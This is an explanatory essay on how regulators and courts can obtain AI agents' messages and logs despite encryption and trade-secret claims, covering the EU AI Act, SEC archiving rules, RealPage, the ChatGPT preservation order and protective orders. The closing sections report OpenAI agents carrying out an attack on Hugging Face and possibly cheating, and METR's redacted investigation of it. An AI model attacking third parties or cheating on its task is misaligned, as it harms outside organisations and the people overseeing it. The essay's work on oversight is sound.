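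White & Case point out in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay affects only the chapter on high-risk systems. The same amendments gave new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. It now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms. Its inspectors may enter a company's premises, examine data on any medium, copy records and ask staff for explanations. The office can also order a company to retain data. If a company resists an inspection, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

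An assistant that a model developer sells under its own name could come under these powers. If the procurement company's agent runs on another company's model, it would not come under them, and national authorities would supervise it. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, those authorities get full access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems. They get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system follows the rules and if other checks have proved insufficient. Article 74 doesn't mention messages, so an authority would have to look for them in the logs or use its general powers to demand documents.

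These authorities may also come across evidence of price-fixing. Article 74 requires national authorities to report, once a year, anything of potential interest to competition authorities. The AI Office, by contrast, may use what it collects in its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act.

### Can a company refuse because of a trade secret?

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the original *Article 113*. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

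In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025) argues that this protection lets companies obstruct regulators. Gauci writes that a company can call a document secret with little evidence, while the regulator must prove that it strictly needs the document. The Act also has no procedure for settling such disputes. Gauci proposes that companies justify their claims within 30 days or give the regulator access in a secure environment.

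This criticism is partly right. A company could gain time by disputing what is strictly necessary, and a log that its owner has to keep for only six months could be deleted in the meantime. But Article 78 restricts what authorities ask for and how they treat it, and does not give companies a right to refuse. The AI Office can also order a company to retain its data and fine it for resisting, which it could not do when Gauci wrote.

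The EU's Court of Justice has rejected similar secrecy claims under privacy law. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency, citing trade secrets, would not properly explain the assessment. The court ruled that the agency must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's trade secrets.

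Margoni and King acknowledge that the ruling concerns the GDPR but think its reasoning extends to the AI Act. They would require the company to prove its claim, and an authority to decide it and record reasons that a court can review. Under this approach, the supplier could ask an authority to keep its discounts in agents' messages confidential, but could not withhold the whole log because it contains them.

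American law leads to a similar result. The Supreme Court wrote in 1979 that trade secrets have no absolute privilege against disclosure in a lawsuit. The federal rules of civil procedure require a company to produce electronic records, translated "into a reasonably usable form" if necessary. A company with the key to its encrypted log would therefore normally have to decrypt it. It couldn't refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination, because American companies, unlike individuals, don't have that right.

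### Financial firms must keep readable copies

The duties described so far mostly concern existing records, but US financial regulation also requires firms to create an archive. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities brokers to keep the business communications they send and receive for at least three years. The rule covers communications by the firm and does not require that a person wrote them, so it should apply to a message in which a broker's trading agent offers bonds to another firm's agent. It also covers internal communications, so a firm would be unwise to assume that messages between two of its own agents are exempt.

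A broker may encrypt its archive, but it must be able to download the records in a "human readable format". It must also name a senior officer or an outside company that undertakes to give regulators access if the firm fails to do so. This resembles key escrow because someone else may have to open the records, but it covers only one firm's archive and does not restrict the encryption of messages in transit.

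The SEC has enforced the rule most heavily over messaging apps. In December 2021 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay the SEC $125 million after employees, including managers, discussed business on WhatsApp, by text message and through personal email. By early 2025 the SEC had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on over 100 firms in similar cases. Some of the apps used end-to-end encryption, but the firms were penalised for failing to keep copies. Fines like these created a market for archiving products, such as the modified messaging apps that TeleMessage sold.

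A bank can comply with the rule and still use AgentMesh or MLS if it logs the plaintext at its own agents. The need to retain readable records, which banks cited in the TLS 1.3 dispute, therefore does not justify weaker encryption between agents. The rule does forbid a bank's agents to delete both the keys and the text as soon as a deal closes, which would be lawful for a bicycle maker.

### What RealPage changed for competitors' agents

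Competition authorities have a special reason to want agents' messages, because competitors can break the law just by sharing information. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, and that the software used this data to recommend prices to all of them, so the landlords did not need to send each other anything.

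In November 2025 the two sides filed a proposed settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old. A monitor would check the company's compliance.

Suppose one company runs sales agents for three cable suppliers and uses all their negotiations to set prices. The agents might never contact each other, so an authority that obtained every message between them would find nothing. It would need the records of the company running the agents, including the data behind each price. A broker that reads all three suppliers' offers could also use them to coordinate prices. End-to-end encryption would prevent this by hiding the offers from the broker, but it would also make direct messages between cartel members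 harder for the authority to read.

Delivery records matter too, as *Eturas* (2016) shows. The administrator of a Lithuanian booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it. But if other evidence showed that an agency knew, and it did nothing to distance itself, an authority could presume that it had taken part in the scheme. People can plausibly say that they never opened a message. It would be harder for a company to deny that its agent acted on the announcement if the agent had decrypted it, passed it to a model and then limited the company's discounts to 3%. A court would still have to decide whether what an agent "knows" counts as the company's knowledge.

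### Orders to stop deleting

In January 2024 the US Department of Justice and the FTC updated their standard letters telling companies to preserve evidence. The letters now expressly cover workplace chat tools and apps that delete messages automatically. The FTC warned that failing to preserve such messages could lead to charges of obstructing justice.

Courts and regulators can penalize companies that fail to preserve messages. Google let its employees choose whether internal chats were deleted after 24 hours, even after Epic Games sued it over its app store. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve the chats, and later told the jury that it could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case. In 2024 the European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages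 with a competitor during an inspection.

Forward secrecy creates a similar problem for operators that keep no readable log, because deleting a key then destroys the message. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit in the US, it must preserve relevant evidence, so it should make its agents keep readable copies from then on. It normally wouldn't face penalties for routine deletions before that point, unless another rule required it to keep the messages.

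A court may even order a company to record something it has never kept. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a site for finding pirated films. The operators had switched off the server logs, but users' requests still passed briefly through the server's memory. The court treated this data as stored information and ordered the operators to start logging it. An agent's plaintext also passes through memory, so a judge could make a similar order for its future messages. Such an order could not recover earlier messages if nobody had kept their text or keys.

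### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. In that lawsuit, a judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspapers in the case wanted to find any conversations where ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to keep conversations that users had asked it to delete. A second judge upheld the order in June, and OpenAI's duty to keep new data under it ended on 26 September.

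The order also covered many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that agents use. If the purchasing agent had run on such an account, a dispute about newspaper articles would have required OpenAI to keep the model's replies, perhaps including the draft of the €1.62 offer. End-to-end encryption between the two agents would not have prevented this, because the model provider would still have received the text in readable form. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which it never stores the text. For a company worried about copies at its model provider, such an agreement is more useful than a promise to delete them after 30 days.

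The order shows that a duty to preserve data can extend far beyond the people in a lawsuit, but it did not require OpenAI to hand the data over. OpenAI kept the conversations in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and the newspapers still had to persuade the court to let them see any.

### Letting a few people read

In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI argued that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to run its own search of the sample for relevant ones. The judge found the disclosure acceptable because OpenAI would first remove details that identified users, and a protective order would restrict who could read the conversations and how they could use them. The second judge agreed in January 2026.

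American courts usually reconcile disclosure with secrecy through protective orders. Suppose the bicycle maker sues the supplier for telling a rival about the bicycle maker's March deadline, and asks for the sales agent's log. The log also contains other customers' discounts. The court can mark those parts "attorneys' eyes only", so that the bicycle maker's outside lawyers and experts may read them but its buyers may not. If the lawyers want to search the log with an AI model, the order should also state which models they may use and whether the models' providers may keep the text.

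In trade-secret lawsuits, the 2016 directive similarly lets European courts limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, often called a confidentiality ring. The group must include at least one person from each side as well as the lawyers. This is fairer to the bicycle maker, which can see the evidence and instruct its lawyers properly, but it protects the supplier less well if the bicycle maker's person also negotiates prices. Gauci notes that in *RegioJet*, a competition case about Czech railways, the Court of Justice accepted that national courts may use such rings when they order disclosure.

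When even handing over copies seems too risky, the owner can let the other side inspect the material without taking it away. Authors who sued OpenAI agreed in 2024 to examine its training data in a secured room, on a computer without internet access. This kind of inspection works for a question that a few experts can settle in a week, but it would be a slow way to read 10 million agent messages unless the computer also had a model to help read them.

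Redaction is more selective, because the owner removes secret passages and discloses the rest. The reader has to trust that the owner removed only what was secret. Salted hashes can prove that the visible parts of a signed document are genuine, but only someone who has seen the full text can judge whether the removed parts were secret.

### OpenAI's redactions

METR's report on the July attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this approach, because the investigators saw the full text and then had to accept cuts. Before they started, OpenAI agreed to let them describe the general scope and terms of their work, but kept the right to remove any other non-public information from the published report.

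OpenAI removed several kinds of detail from the public version of METR's report as intellectual property. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed only thirty such quotations in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets and marked the parts it was unsure about. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the name of the agent that organised much of the work. The report calls this agent PHASEONE[big].

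There is a commercial reason to limit quotations. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. But a paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation, particularly on questions where a single word can matter, such as whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong. Where the report paraphrases, readers have to rely on METR's interpretation.

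METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The two sides had agreed in advance to try to find wording that described each cut. If they could not agree on wording for an important cut, the statement would reflect that. This made it hard for OpenAI to conceal that it had removed something the investigators considered important, even though it could still withhold the information itself.

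This assurance is more credible than a company's own word because the people who gave it had read the originals and METR took no payment beyond the free API credits. But METR discloses in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage others from inviting them. METR acknowledges that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

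Press criticism focused on what OpenAI left out of its report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, all code, and all of the agents' messages. Hugging Face had published specific lines of code in its account a month earlier. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge whether its wording encouraged the agents to cheat. METR's report quotes both messages and reasoning, even with OpenAI's cuts, so outside investigators published more of the evidence than OpenAI did in its own report.

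The arrangement was still inadequate by the standard that Margoni and King and Gauci defend, because OpenAI decided what counted as its own secret. METR could object in public but could not overrule the company. An authority with legal powers could have made that decision instead, though probably not as quickly. METR's team was at OpenAI eight days after the company admitted responsibility and published within a month, while a court fight over confidentiality can easily take longer. The two approaches can also be combined. METR gave OpenAI its private report, which included the original quotations, so a regulator with the power to demand documents could compare it with the published version and check whether the cuts were justified.
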